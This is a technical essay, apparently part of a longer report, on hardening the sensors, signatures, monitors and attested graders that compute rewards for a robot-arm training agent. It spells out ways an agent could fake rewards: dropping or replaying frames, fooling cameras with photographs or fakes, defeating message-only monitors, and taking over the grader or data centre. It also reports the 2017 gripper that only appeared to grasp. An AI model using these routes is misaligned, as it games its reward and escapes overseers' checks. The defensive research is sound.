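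An agent that controls the network between camera and grader now has few ways to fake a reading. If it replays yesterday's frame of a full tray, the frame carries yesterday's challenge, and editing that field invalidates the signature. A frame from the neighbouring bench's camera has a valid certificate but the wrong serial number.

Leaving frames out is a subtler attack because every frame that arrives is genuine. The grasp detector described earlier reports success after detecting the object in five consecutive frames. An agent could make five scattered false detections look consecutive by deleting the frames between them, but the deletions would leave gaps in the counter.

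However, the grader can't detect a missing frame from the counter until a later frame arrives. If the part drops into the tray and bounces out, an agent could cut the connection just before the bounce, leaving the grader with an unbroken sequence that ends early. The engineers need a further rule, for instance that an attempt earns nothing unless the frames continue for two seconds after the gripper opens. The challenges must also be unpredictable. Otherwise, the agent could fill the tray once, have the camera sign that scene with next week's challenges, and save the signed frames for later.

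A photographer has no grader to send a challenge, so Apple uses signed time tokens. The phone fetches one from Apple's timestamp service every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest. Nobody could have known that token before the service issued it, so including it in the signed data proves that the sensor signed the picture afterwards. The phone requests a second token after the capture to set the latest possible time. Engadget reports that if the first token fails its check, the earliest possible date falls back to 31 March 2026. A 15-minute window may be good enough for a news photograph, but a robot arm could fill and empty its tray many times in that period.

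Signing is fast enough for video. *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things* describes a 2018 prototype with a 666 MHz processor that took 2.5 milliseconds to compute a keyed checksum of a 640 × 480 frame and 6.27 milliseconds to sign the checksum. At that speed, it could process 114 frames a second.

*FrameProv* (2020) presents a scheme that needs only one signature for a whole recording. A small trusted component beside the sensor creates an opening frame with the time and a sequence number. It hashes that frame and writes the hash into the first real frame as a row of pixels, then hashes the resulting frame and writes that hash into the second, and so on. When the recording stops, the component signs the last hash together with the number of frames. Anyone who later removes, swaps or edits a frame breaks the chain. Because the signature comes only at the end, the scheme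 would suit training that gives a reward for each completed attempt, but not training that gives one at every step.

### Sensor chip, camera processor or host computer

The trusted computing base includes everything that handles the picture before it is signed. Researchers have considered where to sign since at least 2010, when Stefan Saroiu and Alec Wolman compared two designs for phones that report sensor data to strangers. Both used a trusted platform module, the key-holding chip introduced earlier. In one design the phone's module attests to the software that reads the sensors, and in the other each sensor has comparable hardware of its own. Peter Gilbert and colleagues also proposed a platform in 2010 that attests to the software collecting and processing the readings. *SensorGuard-RV* (2026), a paper on protecting sensor data in small devices, notes that Saroiu and Wolman's two designs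 need different hardware and give different guarantees.

Apple has chosen to sign images on the sensor chip. The sensor boots into a special mode and signs the pixels immediately after capture, and Apple says that the chip's firmware, its built-in software, cannot modify them. If it could, corrupt firmware would produce false pictures with valid signatures. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malware in the laser scanners of autonomous vehicles, warns that sensors often lack the firmware checks that protect a vehicle's main computer. Even where the maker signs the firmware, the signature typically doesn't cover calibration tables and settings that also affect the output. A changed calibration table in the workbench camera might shift the image so that a part beside the tray appears to be in the tray.

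Signing in the camera's processor requires no special sensor, but the picture has to reach the processor intact. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes an encrypted and authenticated image stream into a TEE on the camera's main chip. The TEE checks the stream, then signs the processed picture before ordinary software can access it. ProvCam, a camera module that Yuxin Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, limits the trusted computing base to the module and covers the whole route from the image sensor to the encoded video. FrameProv puts the trusted component and the sensor in one tamper-evident package, so an attacker can't feed in false frames without breaking the package and leaving traces.

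A host computer can also do the signing, so the camera can be an ordinary one. *Vronicle* (2021) describes a version that runs as a normal Android app and asks Google to attest the phone. An attacker could take over the phone after this check but before filming, so the app requests a second attestation when the recording ends. A second version runs the camera app inside a TEE, which the designers consider more secure. In some designs, the isolated program passes on only a conclusion. Help Net Security's *Apple details Secure Exclaves, isolated runtimes for camera and microphone data* (2026) describes a home device on which isolated programs recognise faces and voices. The main operating system receives only a person's identifier, position and a confidence level, and it cannot read or modify the data inside those programs. A similar program at the workbench could send the grader a judgement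 on whether the tray holds a part.

A signing sensor avoids some weaknesses of signing on the host. If someone plugs a false camera into the cable, the host will sign any picture it supplies unless the connection is authenticated. IlSoftware.it's *Apple Reference Image firma le foto* makes the same point about apps: if an app hashes and signs a file, the signature shows only that the file passed through that app. The article also describes Proof of Capture, a signing camera that hobbyists can build for under €100 from a Raspberry Pi, a standard camera module and a separate chip for the keys. The key is well protected, but the camera module has no key of its own, so users presumably have to trust the Raspberry Pi to have the chip sign what the camera captured.

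### A machine-checked proof for the host

*Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) proves that a host-based reader can work even when most of the software around it is hostile. It models a processor that permits access to memory only through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each specify a region and the actions allowed there. A program can request that the processor make it an enclave, meaning an isolated component. The processor scans all of memory to check that no other token overlaps the enclave's region. It then gives the enclave keys tied to a hash of its code, so others can recognise messages that this exact program attested.

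One of their three case studies is a trusted sensor. An enclave reads the sensor and attests the value, and untrusted code carries it to the client. The researchers first prove that the enclave attests only correct readings. They combine this with a general theorem that no code on the machine can produce an attested message that breaks the enclave's rule. Together these give a guarantee about the value the client accepts, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked every step. The result covers every program that the modelled machine could run, including attacks that no one thought to test.

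The proof assumes that the hardware and firmware behave as the model describes and that the reader has exclusive access to the sensor. It represents the sensor as a memory address that holds a set value. For the robot arm, the theorem would therefore mean that if the right number is in that address, the grader gets it. The model doesn't cover how the lens, sensor chip and cable produce that number from a part in a tray. Real hosts can also fail to provide the exclusive access that the proof requires. *SensorGuard-RV* notes that one earlier design for small devices keeps the driver software in the trusted computing base and doesn't restrict components that write to memory without going through the processor.

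### Content credentials and the Nikon case

C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, brought signed photographs to working photographers. A camera that follows the standard attaches a signed record of where the picture came from, called a manifest, which websites and editing programs can check. Nikon joined the coalition in 2021 and released firmware 2.00 for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. The update added Nikon's Authenticity Service, which is aimed mainly at media organisations.

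About a week later a user, Adam Horshack, showed how to make the camera sign a picture it had never taken. Nikon Rumors published his report in *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). The camera can blend several exposures into one image, and the user can choose an existing file on the memory card as the first exposure. According to Z System User's *Nikon Z System News and Commentary*, the flaw was that the camera didn't check whether that file was authentic. The Lighten blending mode presumably keeps the brighter of two pixels, so a second exposure with the lens covered would leave the stored picture unchanged.

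Horshack then used generative AI to make an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and loaded it as the first exposure. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the camera signed the result, which passed validation and was an exact digital copy of the AI-generated image, not a photo of a screen. Nikon confirmed a fault in the service and suspended it. Its notice of 5 September did not identify the fault, but the multiple-exposure trick was almost certainly the reason for the suspension, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that Nikon later announced it would revoke every certificate it had issued.

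Horshack didn't need to steal a key or break any cryptography, because the camera signed images at the end of a processing chain and the memory card offered a second way into that chain. Apple criticises C2PA systems for this weakness, arguing that if a signature is added after processing, an attacker can tamper with the image at any earlier step. Apple is selling an alternative, but the Nikon case supports its argument. An agent that can write to a camera's storage or change its settings could get false images signed in a similar way, without touching the scene. At the workbench, engineers should therefore disable every mode that mixes stored images into new ones, or choose a camera that signs images before processing them.

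Apple's system is much newer. The phones went on sale in more than 65 countries on 18 September 2026. Help Net Security's *Apple is building photo verification for the people who need it most* (2026) notes that the feature is missing in China and that phones in the EU cannot capture reference images. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers objected that someone could still photograph a screen. Moving the signing step elsewhere would not prevent that.

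### What revocation can repair

When a manufacturer revokes a certificate, it tells everyone to stop accepting signatures from that key. This works well against future misuse if receivers check for revocations, but many may not. heise online's *Photo news* reports that other websites for checking credentials continued to accept Horshack's forgeries. The suspension was weaker still. PetaPixel explains that it only stopped new users from installing certificates.

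Cancelling a camera's certificate also casts doubt on its genuine pictures, because their signatures are as valid as those on the forged ones. Apple can revoke either a single photo or everything from one sensor, but this helps only if somebody notices the forgery. Engadget describes one way to detect forgeries, in which a neural network checks whether the data look like the output of an iPhone sensor and keeps a running score for each sensor.

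Training raises a problem that news photography doesn't have. Suppose the engineers discover on Friday that an agent has been feeding stored pictures through the workbench camera since Monday. They can refuse all further frames, but four days of false rewards have already changed the agent's parameters. To undo this, they would have to restore a copy of the agent from before Monday and retrain it. That requires saved copies and a log of which frames went into which update, both stored where the agent can't alter them. If Turner's account of training is right, an agent that isn't restored may keep its tendency to tamper after the camera is fixed.

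### Signatures and processed images

A signature covers exact bytes, so any processing invalidates it. Cropping a frame to the tray, compressing it or reducing it to a list of features produces new data that the camera did not sign. Even producing a viewable picture from raw sensor output requires processing, because each pixel records only one colour and software has to fill in the others.

At the workbench, the simplest solution is to send the original frame to the grader and process it there after the signature check. An uncompressed 640 × 480 frame at two bytes per pixel is 614,400 bytes, so sending 30 frames a second requires a bandwidth of about 18 megabytes per second. A local network can handle that for one camera, but might not for hundreds of high-resolution cameras.

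Another option is attested transformation, in which a program in a TEE checks the camera's signature, processes the frame and signs the result. Remote attestation shows which program did the processing. Apple does this in its cloud, where a service checks the signatures, turns the raw data into a JPEG and has it signed. In 2011 Gilbert and colleagues explored a looser variant called YouProve, which lets users edit with any app they like. Trusted software on the phone compares the edited photo or recording with the original and issues a certificate describing how well the edited version preserves it.

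Attestation still doesn't show that a program behaves as it should. Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this with two image-processing programs in a simplified model of Apple's system. Both programs were on the list of approved software, passed the same checks, and returned byte-for-byte identical JPEGs for 27 photographs. But one also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per image, enough to reconstruct almost perfectly the 64 × 64 version it had analysed. The experiment ran on ordinary computers with a simulated root of trust, and the researchers do not claim that Apple secretly keeps such data.

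A hidden copy violates privacy but leaves the reward correct. The same gap would be more dangerous if an approved program altered the picture. A training team is better placed than Apple's customers because it can write and inspect its own short cropping program, then accept only that program's code measurement instead of a long list.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a TEE. They let someone prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *PhotoProof* (Naveh and Tromer, 2016) uses them to show that a picture was made from an authentic original using only permitted edits. Anyone can check the proof, and anyone who makes another permitted edit can extend it. The proof for a cropped image reveals nothing about the parts cut away. A factory could then crop out the workers beside the tray before publishing frames, and still prove that the frames came from an authentic original.

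Someone still has to decide which edits to permit, and even a legitimate edit can hide evidence. If the arm holds up its photograph of a full tray and the photograph is slightly too small, the full frame will show the photograph's edges and the gripper holding it. A legitimate crop to the tray area would remove both.

Proofs of this kind also tend to be slow. A camera running at 30 frames a second has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and the 2018 prototype secured each frame in under 9. The fastest proof that Liao and colleagues reported for their scoring service would have to be about 1,500 times faster to keep up. A proof that an image was cropped correctly should be faster to produce, since cropping is far simpler than running a language model, but it may still be too slow. Engineers might instead generate a proof for only the final frame of each attempt, or check a random sample afterwards.

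Training often adds one more kind of processing, because it stores past frames and draws on them in random order. A chain like FrameProv's is of little use for checking such a shuffled batch. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, authenticate data as they enter the memory of the graphics processor that does the training. One of their methods uses a hash with a convenient property: for two sets of data with nothing in common,

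LtHash(S₁) + LtHash(S₂) = LtHash(S₁ ∪ S₂)

The graphics processor can therefore hash the items in parallel and add the results in any order. On datasets, this was up to 180 times faster than checking on an ordinary processor. The method detects changes made before the data reach the graphics processor, but it assumes the computer running the check is secure. The grader would also have to check the counters and challenges before storing the frames, while the frames' original order is still known.

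## Deceiving a genuine sensor, and how far sensors can be hardened

A robot can mislead the people who judge it without interfering with their camera. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare short clips of simulated robots, inferred a reward function from their choices, and trained the robots to maximise it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that one robot, which was supposed to grasp objects, instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that the robot only appeared to be grasping it.

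The camera in this case worked correctly. A picture has no depth, so a gripper in front of a ball can look much like a gripper around it. If the camera had signed every frame, the signatures would all have been valid. The robot probably wasn't planning to deceive anyone. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Similarly, Al-Eryani (2026) points out in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* that a phone in a mobile network can deliberately cause poor reception, report it truthfully, and pass every cryptographic check.

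### Photographs of screens

Vilesov, Tian and colleagues (2024) tried the photograph trick on signed pictures in *Solutions to Deepfakes*. They generated an image with AI and photographed it using ProofMode, an app that attaches C2PA credentials, and the result passed verification as a camera image. *Signing Right Away* describes software that signs whatever pixels it receives as "garbage in, gospel out" and proposes a protected path from the sensor to the signing program. That path wouldn't help here, because the sensor really did capture those pixels.

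Rephotographing an image also hides evidence of how it was made. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misleading images online, calls this the analog gap. Forensic tools look for faint statistical traces left by editing or image-generation software, and a second photograph can destroy them. The new picture is also a genuine camera image, so a check like the one Engadget described, which tests whether data look like the output of an iPhone sensor, should find little.

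A detector can look for signs of the screen instead. *Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) trained a neural network to recognise moiré patterns (the ripples that appear when a screen's pixel grid overlaps with the camera's), blurred edges and uneven lighting. The network classified 98.89 per cent of its test images correctly. It was less reliable on high-quality photographs of modern OLED screens, and the paper left deliberate attempts to fool it for future work.

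That last gap matters most for training, because reinforcement learning would select for images that beat the detector, and the test images were not chosen that way. If the detector missed 1.11 per cent of the photographs that a robot arm held up, an arm that tried 1,000 different photographs would find about 11 that worked, and training would then favour those. Vilesov and colleagues make a similar argument about detecting AI-generated images, since the builder of a generator can refine it against the detector.

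### Lidar and other sensors

Cameras aren't unusually easy to fool. Fang, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation*, describe sound waves that disturb gyroscopes and accelerometers at their resonant frequencies, and false satellite signals that mislead GPS receivers. Radar has a particularly simple weakness. It measures distance by timing an echo:

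d = cθ / 2

Here c is the speed of light and θ is the delay before the echo returns. An attacker who records the pulse and plays it back with an extra delay τ adds cτ/2 to the measured distance. An extra delay of ten billionths of a second makes the object appear about 1.5 metres further away.

Lidar works on the same principle with laser light, and many robots use it to locate themselves. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) tested an attack on a robot-like mobile rig carrying a lidar and an inertial sensor. The attackers aimed a laser device at the lidar while three widely used algorithms estimated the rig's position. An attack counted as successful if the estimated path departed far enough from the path without an attack. Nearly 100 per cent of attacks succeeded against all three algorithms.

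*SLAMSpoof* (2025), an earlier study on a ground robot, produced position errors of several metres. Adding false points worked better than removing real ones in simulation, but worse outdoors. The attackers could add false points to only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 scanning layers.

Other attacks don't use light. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference to hide a car from the lidar on a slowly moving vehicle. The attack succeeded in 436 of 500 frames (87.2 per cent) when the distance between the cars kept changing, and in 167 of 200 (83.5 per cent) when the angle between them kept changing. These frames came from only seven trials, so they are weaker evidence than 700 independent tests would be. The attacker also had to be within about four metres.

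People carried out these attacks with equipment that a robot arm at a workbench wouldn't have, so the success rates are better evidence about the sensors than about what an agent could do. But *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that ordinary mirrors are enough to make objects appear in lidar data or disappear from it, and an arm that handles polished metal parts already has something close to a mirror.

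### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

The usual defence is to add more sensors. When they all measure the same quantity directly, the voting rule described earlier lets n sensors tolerate q false ones if n ≥ 2q + 1. Many systems are more complicated because they move and each sensor measures only part of what matters.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out the rule for linear systems. They describe a system by two equations:

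x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

The state x might contain the position and speed of a part on a conveyor belt. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one moment to the next, and C describes what each sensor measures. The readings are y, and e contains whatever the attacker adds to them. The entry of e for a sensor can be any number if the attacker controls that sensor, and is zero otherwise.

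The state can be recovered despite any q false sensors exactly when the remaining sensors would still determine it after any 2q were removed. If two states give different readings on only 2q sensors, an attacker can change half of those readings to match the wrong state. Then q readings match only the true state, q match only the wrong one, and the rest match both. Either state would imply q false sensors, so no amount of computation can determine which is the true one.

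For example, suppose five sensors watch a part moving along the belt at constant speed. Some measure its position and the others measure its speed. The position sensors also provide the speed, since it can be calculated from two successive positions. A speed sensor gives the same reading wherever the part is, so only the position sensors can distinguish two states with the same speed but different positions.

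| Position sensors | Speed sensors | False sensors tolerated if the grader needs the position | False sensors tolerated if it needs only the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With two position sensors, one false reading can create a tie that the three speed sensors can't break. The last column shows that the system can tolerate more false readings when the sensors have less to determine. Al-Eryani proved a general version of this, in which the sensors need to determine only the quantity that matters for safety. In one simulated mobile network, the system could tolerate three corrupted measurements instead of one when the safety condition concerned the total load rather than the load in every cell.

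Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate the largest possible number of corrupted sensors, which for five sensors is two. The conveyor is an exception because the part's speed doesn't depend on its position at all. If the belt ran very slightly faster at one end, the conveyor would no longer be an exception in theory, but in practice noise would hide the difference. Al-Eryani found that such small differences can make a system appear to tolerate more corruption than it really can. When he estimated one network's equations from data, it appeared to tolerate three corrupted measurements instead of one. He got the correct number once he ignored differences too small to be useful.

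The theorem also assumes that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. The assumption is less realistic for an arm that can move a photograph from one camera to another in a second or two.

Fang and colleagues assume an attacker can change which sensors it attacks, and how many, at every step. A common alternative to voting, learning what normal data look like and rejecting anything unusual, can be fooled by substituting a different normal sequence, such as a recording of a part dropping into the tray. The researchers therefore also compare each reading with a prediction from earlier data that seemed clean. In experiments against attackers who didn't know about this defence, the method did about as well as one given a list of the false sensors. Attackers who knew about it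 did more damage, though extra checks limited the worst case.

### When one action deceives several sensors

All of these results assume a limit on how many sensors are false. But an agent's effort depends on how many actions it must take, and one action may deceive every sensor. Suppose each of five cameras above the tray has a 10 per cent chance of being fooled. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least three fail is about 0.9 per cent. If the same object fools either all the cameras or none, the chance remains 10 per cent, so the four extra cameras add no protection.

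Using different kinds of sensors can make deception harder. Suppose the bench has an overhead camera, a side camera, a depth sensor, a scale under the tray and a metal detector, and the grader gives a reward if at least three of them indicate that a part is present.

| What the arm does | Sensors that indicate a part | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a photograph in front of the overhead camera | Overhead camera | No |
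| Presses its metal gripper on the empty tray | Scale, metal detector | No |
| Puts a painted cardboard copy in the tray | Both cameras, depth sensor | Yes |
| Puts in scrap metal of the right shape and weight | All five | Yes |

The system tolerates two false sensors, as the rule predicts, but the cardboard copy deceives three at once. Engineers therefore need to count how many sensors each action available to the agent would deceive. This is harder than counting sensors, because they have to think of the actions first.

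They could require all five sensors to agree, which would defeat the cardboard copy. But *Seeing is Deceiving* notes that lidar and cameras can disagree without any tampering when the light is poor or something blocks the view. At a workbench, the arm itself often blocks the view. If each sensor independently misses a real part 5 per cent of the time, all five detect it only 77 per cent of the time. The rule would then withhold almost a quarter of the rewards for honest work, which makes tampering relatively more attractive.

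Each new kind of sensor also adds a way in which a fake must resemble a real part. For a simple task, the easiest object to make that passes every test may be a real part, so the arm has no reason to fake one. This is less likely when the result is hard to measure. If the arm had to weld two parts together, for instance, a weld with a hidden crack could look, weigh and feel the same as a sound one and be much easier to make.

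### A monitor that reads only messages

Redundancy can also fail when the extra reports come from other AI agents. *Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, in mobile networks where AI agents exchange reports and decide together how to run the equipment, each agent score how trustworthy the others' messages are. A message scores high if its sender is confident and its content is close to what the receiver would expect from an agent with access to the same data. In the paper's test, the method identified an agent that had misread its data even though three of its four neighbours agreed with it.

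Al-Eryani shows that this type of check fails against an attacker who falsifies the data. He considers a monitor that watches a learned controller and switches to a simpler, verified one if the network approaches an unsafe state. The monitor can't guarantee safety against any corruption if it reads only the agents' messages and the attacker can reach all the data behind them.

Al-Eryani tested this with five simulated agents. Each drew the correct conclusion from the data it saw, so their messages stayed consistent. The network left its safe range and reached a load deviation 35 times the limit, but the lowest trust score was 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The monitor did work against an ordinary mistake. When he altered one agent's report, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

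The general result follows almost directly from its assumption that the attacker can reach everything the monitor reads. If some agents had data that the attacker couldn't reach, their messages could serve as independent evidence. Al-Eryani's paper also has only one author and uses a simplified simulation. It is still a useful warning against treating agreement among agents as confirmation, because agents that share a false source will agree.

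Al-Eryani endorses advice, which he attributes to Chergui and colleagues, to connect at least one agent in each control loop to hardware counters. The base station keeps these counts itself, for example of the connections it has admitted. Phones can affect them by generating real traffic, but can't forge them. Even one counter gives the monitor a reading that can contradict an account all the agents agree on. But it only helps with the quantity it counts, and Al-Eryani didn't measure the effect of a single counter.

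He did test more counters on a simulated ring of six cells with six measurements from phones. The system tolerated one corrupted phone measurement with two counters and all six with three, because three counters were enough to determine the state without the phones. In one comparison of locations, two counters in neighbouring cells worked better than two on opposite sides of the ring, though he warns that another layout could reverse this.

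The equivalent at the workbench would be a small set of instruments that the arm can't reach or manipulate and that can show whether a part is in the tray. With such a set, engineers could add any number of cameras within the arm's reach without making the grader easier to deceive, as long as the grader ignored those cameras whenever their readings conflicted with those of the protected instruments.

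### Active challenges and depth

An active challenge sends something unpredictable into the scene and checks the response. The random number in the signed-reading protocol enters only the message, so it doesn't test the scene. A grader could do so by switching on four lamps around the tray in random order. A real part would cast a different shadow under each lamp, while the shadow in a printed photograph would stay the same. Al-Eryani points out that a related defence, which adds a hidden random signal to a control system, requires the monitor to act on the system as well as read from it. The grader would therefore need sole control of the lamps.

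The arm could still deceive the sensor with a screen that displayed the correct shadows quickly enough, and a fast computer may be able to produce each image in the time between two ordinary video frames. A challenge works only while faking the response in time is harder than having the real object there.

Some lidars already use such challenges. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles' lidars, describes newer models that randomly vary the timing of their laser pulses and give each pulse a recognisable fingerprint. This makes it harder to insert false objects, because the attacker has to match pulses they can't predict. But attackers can still hide real objects by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses, which don't have to match the lidar's own.

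Reward design should account for this difference. An arm rewarded for a part in the tray gains nothing by hiding the part, but a cleaning robot rewarded for an empty floor would gain from hiding the mess. The robot's grader should therefore treat a missing echo as a fault rather than as proof that the floor is clean.

Depth sensing is a direct way to detect flat fakes. Vilesov and colleagues explain that even one camera can measure depth if it moves slightly, since near objects shift more than distant ones. Comparing the views from two cameras also gives depth, and can show whether everything in the scene lies on a single plane, as it would on a screen. Depth sensing would expose an ordinary photograph, and might have exposed the 2017 gripper, which was nearer to the camera than the object it appeared to hold.

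Better fakes can defeat some of these checks. The researchers note that a display that sends a different picture to each camera, like a virtual-reality headset, could fool a pair of cameras. More elaborate displays could also fool methods that estimate depth from blur. The researchers prefer to measure additional properties of light, such as its travel time or its polarisation (the direction in which its waves vibrate), because these are harder to imitate, though each added measurement makes the camera more expensive.

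Photography poses a further problem because some genuine subjects, such as paintings and documents, are flat. Vilesov and colleagues suggest labelling each picture as flat or three-dimensional and letting viewers draw their own conclusions. The workbench is an easier case because engineers know the tray has depth and can reject any flat image. The cardboard copy would still pass because it also has depth.

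### Making tampering harder than the task

All of these defences are meant to make deception harder than honest work. Paul Christiano, the lead researcher on the 2017 paper, considered how far this idea could go in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, a 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The post concerns a powerful AI that chooses actions by predicting what the sensors will show. If tampering is the easier way to get good readings, a search for good readings will tend to find it.

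ARC would prefer to detect tampering by examining the AI's internal workings. Sensors can show a good result because it is real or because someone has faked it, and these two causes might leave different traces in the AI's predictions. Christiano isn't sure that anyone could always tell them apart, and uses a test for prime numbers to explain why. The Fermat test raises a number a to the power n, divides by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime n passes for every smaller a, but so does 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. Someone who used the test to search for primes with a rare extra property might therefore find a composite number like 561 instead.

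For a long time mathematicians had only the weaker kind of test, though they later found better ones. An AI might similarly predict good readings without containing any efficient way to tell a real success from a fake, and then inspecting it wouldn't help. Christiano estimated a chance of about 20 per cent that some precise version of the opposite claim, that different causes can always be told apart, is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

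Hardening the sensors is one of his fallback options. Engineers would install many redundant sensors, study how each could fail, and test them with deliberate attacks. He gives several reasons for thinking this might work. Other AI systems could help design the sensors and look for weaknesses. The defenders could also go through the records afterwards and reject anything that might be the result of tampering, even if it probably wasn't, so they wouldn't need a sensor that detects every attack as it happens. Many of the most worrying plans also involve building another agent to do the tampering, and people could watch closely for that.

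The AI itself could take part in the deliberate attacks. One suggestion is to reward it for making a single sensor disagree with all the others, then study how it did so and repair the weakness. However, this trains the AI to tamper.

Christiano also gives two reasons to worry about relying on hardened sensors. First, if the sensor reading an AI predicts is whatever eventually appears in a dataset in some data centre, the AI could ignore the sensors and take over the data centre. It could then erase any evidence the sensors had recorded. Better cameras wouldn't prevent this, because the attack happens after the recording is made.

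The second is that the most capable AI systems would, in a strong sense, want to tamper, and only a favourable balance of physical power would stop them. One mistaken assumption or outside shock could make such a world collapse. Gradual improvements might even hide the danger, because, as Christiano warns, if engineers keep repairing their measurements, AI systems could work well for a long time and then suddenly start tampering on a catastrophic scale. OpenAI's white lines were a small repair of this kind, since they stopped one illusion without making the robot less likely to learn another.

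Christiano also considers a less demanding goal, making sensors so robust that an agent can't tamper with them by accident. An arm that moves at random will sometimes knock a camera aside, but it will almost never hold a correctly sized photograph at the right distance from the lens. If successful tampering always required deliberate effort, engineers could look for signs of that effort inside the AI. He sees this search as the main difficulty, since an AI might come up with successful plans without distinguishing real success from tampering.

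This seems the most practical goal for training today. It would keep the arm from finding a false reward by accident in its first thousand attempts, even if it couldn't stop a far more capable agent.

### A cryptographic tag inside a diamond

ARC often illustrates the problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. In the comments below the post, one reader suggested putting a tiny light-powered security tag with a secret key inside the diamond. A laser would shine random challenges into the vault, and the tag would answer with flashes of light that a high-speed camera would record. The answers would form a zero-knowledge proof that the tag holds the key.

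This combines an active challenge with cryptography. An AI that controlled the camera feed could fake a perfect picture of the diamond, but it couldn't produce the right flashes without the key. It would have to extract the key from the tag, swap the diamond for a copy that contained the tag, or redirect the light to and from the real tag. The commenter added that it would have to do so between two camera frames, or the people watching would notice a missing response.

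According to the reply, it is quite plausible that sensors could be hardened even against attackers with abilities far beyond any human's, and tamper-proof hardware that destroys its own secrets is a relevant tool. This is presumably because a clever attacker's guess at a long secret key is no more likely to be right than anyone else's.

However, the reply identified the tagging step as the weak point. Cryptography can stop an AI from forging the signals on their way to the data centre, but the tag proves only that something with the key is answering. People care about the diamond, and its link to the tag is physical. Hardware could destroy the key when somebody tries to separate the tag from the diamond, but it would need another sensor to detect the attempt, and that sensor can be deceived as well.

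A tag in each metal part at the workbench would have the same weakness. The cardboard copy would fail because it couldn't answer the challenge, but the arm might pry the tag out of a part and drop it into the tray. It might also leave the part on the bench and place a small device in the tray to relay the signals. Light travels about 300 kilometres in one millisecond, the time between frames at 1,000 frames a second, so the extra distance would cause no noticeable delay.

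The tag also works only when the thing being protected is a single object that can carry a secret, such as a diamond or a metal part. Many things that people want from an AI, such as a sound business plan or a patient's recovery, cannot carry one. The commenter doubted that the method would extend much beyond the vault. The person who replied wanted a better solution to AI alignment than one that rested entirely on something like sensor hardening.

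## Computing the reward in attested hardware

A signed frame from the workbench camera helps only if the right program scores it. An agent that had taken over the grader's operating system could leave the frame unchanged but replace the classifier, or skip the classifier and send a reward of 1. Running the grader in an attested TEE is meant to prevent both attacks.

### From a random challenge to a signed reward

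Suppose the grader runs in a TEE on an AMD processor near the bench, the verifier runs on a computer the agent can't reach, and the training program runs on a third machine. The protocol has six steps:

1. The verifier picks a long random number N, the challenge, and sends it to the grader.
2. The grader creates a new key pair inside its encrypted memory. It keeps the private key sk there and computes H(N, pk), a hash of the challenge and the public key.
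3. The grader passes this hash to the security processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The security processor signs a report containing the hash, the code measurement and the firmware version.
4. The verifier checks the report. If everything is in order, it gives pk to the training program.
5. For each frame, the grader checks the camera's signature, counter, time and challenge, runs the classifier, and signs a record of the reward with sk.
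6. The training program accepts a reward only if it arrives in such a record.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying an old report. The public key links the report to the rewards that follow. If the report contained only the challenge, an agent that controlled the network could let the genuine grader answer the challenge and then send rewards from a program of its own. The grader has to create the key after it starts, because anyone with a copy of its code could read a key stored in the code.

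Signing each reward is also much faster than attesting it. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, the TEE took about 98 milliseconds to produce an attestation, almost three times the interval between frames at 30 frames a second. An ordinary signature takes a few milliseconds even on a slow processor.

### What the verifier checks

The verifier first checks the certificates. AMD's root key certifies a key for each processor family, the family key certifies a key for each chip, and the chip's key signs the report. Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to store their own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could substitute a false one during a download. The verifier also checks AMD's list of revoked certificates.

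Next, the verifier checks the firmware version and rejects anything older than a minimum it sets. A chip derives its signing key from secrets set in the factory and from the versions of its firmware, so each update gives it a different key and certificate. A chip with old, vulnerable firmware therefore can't produce a report that appears to come from newer firmware, unless somebody extracts the factory secrets. The verifier also rejects any machine that permits debugging, because debugging would let outsiders inspect the grader's memory.

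The last check compares the code measurement with the reference value. AMD's security processor builds the measurement one page of memory at a time:

D_i = SHA-384(D_{i−1}, hash of page i, its address, its type, its permissions)

Each D_i includes the one before it. Changing one byte, moving a page or loading two pages in a different order therefore changes the final value. To know what value to expect, the engineers must be able to rebuild the grader byte for byte. Even a timestamp that the build process writes into a file would produce a mismatch.

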